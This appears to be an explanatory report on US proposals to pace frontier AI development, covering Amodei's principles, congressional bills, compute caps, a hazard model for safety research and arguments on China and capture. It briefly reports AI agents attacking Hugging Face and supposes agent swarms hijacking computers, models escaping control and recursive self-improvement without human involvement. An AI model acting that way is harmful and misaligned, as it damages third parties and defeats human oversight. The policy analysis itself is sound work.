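Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was doing more of the work of building its successors, and that this progress could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. METR's later study of Anthropic supports the first reason. The second is more speculative,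 because OpenAI's agents had a narrow aim and the company could still shut them down.

Amodei saw little point in the pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive or attack anyone coherently, so studying them to make stronger ones safe would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

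Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed within hours and promised to let outside evaluators in (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", although Anthropic is a major customer of his data centres. Demis Hassabis's own plan relies on a standards body.

### Amodei's five principles

The September essay set out three steps. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, then companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and finally democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for American legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes them:

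1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations test frontier models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government can block a release, an internal use or a training run, following a defined procedure.
3. Every frontier company gives embedded evaluators roughly the access its employees have.
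4. A speed limit prevents recursive self-improvement without human involvement.
5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The second principle would give the federal government the blocking power that California's law lacks. The fifth is probably the hardest to turn into a rule, because a regulator would need an agreed measure of capability. But a model's benchmark score can change greatly with the software around it, as Astra's did.

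Amodei still considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable, since it would delay AI's benefits and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Anthropic has taken smaller steps on its own. It postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, and it now waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research that would make future models more capable.

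The effect of such a wait depends on how fast models succeed one another. If a new generation takes 90 days and cannot begin until the wait is over, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by 16%. If AI researchers cut the cycle to 14 days, the same wait would double it. A fixed waiting period therefore slows development only slightly now, and slows it most when recursive self-improvement is fastest.

### Approval, liability, limits and bans

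Three major proposals on frontier AI were before Congress in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None would override stronger state laws.

Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, independent organisations would evaluate advanced models and developers would need approval to release them, as in a licensing system. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use and before release, and models would have to meet government standards. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, like the MONITOR Act, relies on independent organisations, but it sets no binding federal safety standards. Whether a law covers internal use matters a great deal for AGI. OpenAI had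 no plans to release the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so requiring approval only for releases would not have stopped the company from running it.

SAFE is the only one of the three that directly limits recursive self-improvement. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office, require a company to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow or on the resources used to develop them. The office could also require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Resource limits would be easier to check than capability limits because inspectors can count chips.

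Liability rules would make developers pay for harm instead of requiring them to get permission. SAFE would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, so a company in Hugging Face's position could claim damages. Amodei, quoted in Mowshowitz's (2026) *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants something closer to ordinary negligence law, in which a company pays if it failed to take reasonable care. He also says that complying with safety legislation should not protect a company from lawsuits.

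Liability deters companies less as the possible harm grows, because a company cannot pay more than it is worth. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion runs a 1% risk of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the developer's expected payment is at most $1 billion, so it has reason to spend far too little on prevention unless the law also requires it to carry enormous insurance.

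In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre proposes limits on computing power. Governments would track large concentrations of chips and prohibit both training an AI system with more than 10²⁷ operations and running one at more than 10²⁰ operations a second. A data centre with a million chips, each doing 400 trillion operations a second, would reach the training limit in 29 days, and a quarter of those chips would be enough to reach the running limit. Governments would have to lower the caps as developers learned to do more with the same number of operations. Aguirre would also impose strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness, on systems that meet his definition of AGI.

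The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, is the most far-reaching proposal. It would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) reports that the bill also covers systems with listed "precursor" traits. A broad list could outlaw useful products, but a narrow one might take effect too late to prevent superintelligence. In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, as a priority for the next Congress.

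| Proposal | Main method | Status in early December 2026 | Likely effect on harm from deployed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent evaluation; power to block dangerous models | Not law | Moderate for cyberattacks, small for most other harms |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Not law | Moderate for cyberattacks, small for most other harms |
| SAFE AI Act | Government testing, liability, limits on capability growth | Discussion draft | Moderate for cyberattacks and for harm by agents |
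| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban on superintelligence and its precursors | Not law | Small, unless the ban covers current models |
| Aguirre's plan | Caps on computing power, strict liability | Not a bill | Small from the caps, larger from liability |

### Who the bills would protect

The last column of the table is a judgement based on what each proposal regulates. Testing for hacking ability could keep some dangerous models away from criminals, though the criminals and spies in Anthropic's report did serious damage without the company's most capable models. SAFE's liability rule is about unintended actions against third parties. It would fit an agent that breaks into a stranger's computer better than a fraud in which the model does what its user intends, or a chatbot that harms the teenager using it. Caps on computing power would hardly affect "nudify" apps or voice cloning,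 because neither requires a frontier model.

Some legislators want to address both kinds of harm together. Senator Maria Cantwell has outlined six principles for tackling "catastrophic risks and other AI harms", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). A coalition that includes Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute gave a shorter list in a September letter to Senate leaders, which ARI (2026) published. The coalition considers binding standards for advanced AI, independent audits and the preservation of state powers the minimum, and mentions safety rules for children's chatbots as also deserving attention.

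### Prospects in Congress

Progress has been slow. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The original FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte sponsored in July, aimed to replace varying state rules with uniform national ones (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Trahan's version keeps stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. SAFE has one Republican backer, Celeste Maloy, who released an outline with two Democrats on 19 November (Office of Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

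Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed, and overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may cooperate because they have seen the consequences of inaction.

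SAFE might come too late even if it passed quickly. It would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt models almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to begin. If it became law in January 2027, those measures would start in mid-2028, when the AI Futures Project expects AI to already outperform the best human AI researchers.

### Moving computing power into safety research

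Another approach would regulate how laboratories use their chips. The AI Futures Project has proposed minimum shares of computing power for customers and for safety research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modelled what such a rule might achieve in the same 18-month scenario as Gan's race between laboratories. Laboratories again start with 50% of their computing power going to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers.

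The model tracks the hazard rate, the chance per month of an irreversible loss of control if it has not happened already. In simplified form, it is

hazard = (*h* + *k* × *v*) × e^(−*S*).

Here *h* is the danger of using a model of a given capability for another month, *k* is the danger of each step to a more capable model, and *v* is the speed of those steps. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers. As in Gan's model of a race, slowing down helps because this knowledge has more time to grow. A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), explains that if the hazard adds up to *H* over the whole period, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). A 75% chance corresponds to an *H* of 1.39.

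| Who gives up computing power | Services lost, as a share of 18 months' services | Longest delay to any capability | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | None | 75% |
| Customers, at a constant rate | 11.5% | None | 58% |
| Customers, mostly early | 11.5% | None | 51% |
| Customers, mostly early | 69.1% | None | 30% |
| Customers and capability research | 69.1% | 2.8 months | 21% |

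In the third row, customers give up the equivalent of about two months of service. Safety research gets more than a third of all computing power at first, and its share falls back to 5% by the time capability is halfway to its endpoint. Starting early helps because knowledge gained in the first months reduces all the danger that comes later. Customers also lose less early on, because there are fewer chips and the models are less useful.

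If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the same approach lowers it to 14%. This fall is much smaller in percentage points than the one from 75% to 51%, but the rule cuts *H* by a little under half in both cases. The share of *H* removed therefore does not depend on accepting the AI Futures Project's very high estimate.

That share depends heavily on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured in these units. Gan inferred it from another of the AI Futures Project's judgements. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), another companion paper, describes a scenario in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. The Project judges that this would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Gan assumed that a 12-month pause at the start would have the same effect and calculated how fast safety knowledge would have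 to grow for that to be true. Gan also assumed that half of safety learning needs no dedicated computing power, while the other half grows with the square root of the power it receives. Raising safety's share of computing power from 5% to 14.8% therefore speeds up learning by only 36%.

The model also assumes that the danger ends once AI outperforms top experts, perhaps because an AI that is still under control can help align its successors. In a variation where the danger continues, the chance of catastrophe is still 99% under a constant rule that reduces customers' services by 11.5%. The model has only one laboratory, which obeys the rule, so it doesn't account for how rivals would respond. The calculation is a good argument for starting safety research early if that research works, but it provides no evidence of how well the research works.

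It also doesn't settle where the extra computing power should come from. According to Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, at least 73% of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. At that level, Gan concludes, the extra power should come from capability research, because customers are already short of it and taking a little from research causes less delay. But the 73% includes free users, so research's share could be low enough to reverse the conclusion.

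A regulator would also have to distinguish safety research from capability research. This is harder than distinguishing training a model from running one, which cloud companies can do, because a method for making models follow instructions may make them both safer and more useful. Anthropic estimates that about 6% of its research computing went to safety, based on its staff's best-effort labels for a single week.

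### Whether China would slow down

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "We can't pause because the Chinese won't pause." He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead on AI. Curi and colleagues describe this as the Trump administration's main worry about a slowdown. It is a serious objection to a long pause in one country, since in models of an AI race, too, a developer may lose by slowing down alone.

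Amodei replies that the United States can slow its own companies and China's at the same time. He would block exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment, stop Chinese companies from renting foreign data centres, protect American models from theft, and crack down on distillation (training a model on another model's answers). Mowshowitz names three bills on chip exports and security that Amodei supports. Such controls are hard to enforce. In early December, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's Jensen Huang about the alleged diversion of the company's chips to China. Huang said he had not known about it.

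The larger the American lead, the longer rules can delay AI development without letting a rival catch up. Gan adopts the AI Futures Project's assumption that a rival would need about a year to catch up, and none of the main rules in Gan's model delays any capability by more than five and a half months. But Kapoor and Narayanan think that openly available models are at most a few months behind the best, in which case a company could lose its lead even with that delay. This objection is weaker against rules that take computing power only from customers, because they do not slow capability research.

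China might also agree to limits, since losing control of AI would endanger it too. Amodei welcomes the White House's steps in September towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help the two governments respond to an escaped model, but it wouldn't limit the models anyone develops.

### Whether companies would write their own rules

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains so much influence over its regulator that the rules serve the industry. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) thinks Amodei is sincere but notes that his proposals would all benefit Anthropic, which was ahead in the race when he made them. Outside evaluators would work beside people who earn several times as much, so Karpf expects many of them to apply for jobs at the company they are checking. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed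 to expose fraud at its client Enron. Chamath Palihapitiya, a venture capitalist, told his followers that Amodei was arguing for ending open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic.

A bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress gave the critics better evidence. Politico published a leaked draft in October. According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the bill was much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and arguably made it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

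Amodei's November essay partly answers the suspicion that Anthropic wants regulation only to burden its competitors. "No one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution," he wrote, and he said that states should be free to pass tougher safety rules in most areas. He also asked for government power to block even internal training. A company with only that motive would have little reason to ask for a power that could stop its own next model. Still, legislators will vote on the text of a bill, and Anthropic's leaked draft is a reason to read that text closely.

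Capture is also a reason for the government to write the standards and employ the evaluators itself, as it would under SAFE. A company could not then fire the evaluators or limit what they examine. Pay would remain a problem, since government salaries are usually lower still. Karpf also points to an option that requires no new legislation, citing former regulator Lina Khan's view that the Federal Trade Commission could already be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for harm.

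### Whether slowing down requires a law

Some opponents of regulation ask why companies that want to slow down don't simply do so. Anthropic's two-month delay shows that a company can. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, six AI and chip companies also promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, with independent auditors and board oversight. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has since told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

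But these measures do not require anyone to slow down, and Gan notes that the accord sets aside no computing power for safety research. Voluntary restraint also fails if one company refuses. Schiff (2026) argues in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that only legislation can require independent monitoring of every company.

Competition law also makes it harder for companies to slow down together. It generally discourages rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, because customers usually suffer. Amodei writes that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Companies can take modest precautions without a new law, but a lasting slowdown across the industry probably requires government action.

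### What a delay would cost

Amodei explains his urgency about AI's benefits by citing his father, who died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AGI would prevent a third of the roughly 60 million deaths each year, a share made up for illustration, delaying it by two years would lead to 40 million more deaths, or about 0.5% of the people now alive.

By Bostrom's reasoning, the delay would still be worthwhile for people now alive if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about half a percentage point. Someone who puts the risk at 10% could reasonably expect two years of alignment work to achieve that. But if the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% by 2100 is right, even removing the whole risk would save fewer lives than would be lost to the delay.

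The calculation probably overstates the harm from pacing, since doctors and scientists could keep using existing models while companies held back more capable ones. Requiring more safety research need not delay new models at all if companies do it with computing power that would otherwise serve customers. But those customers include hospitals and medical researchers, and rationing their use could slow the search for treatments, so a regulator would have reason to exempt medical uses.
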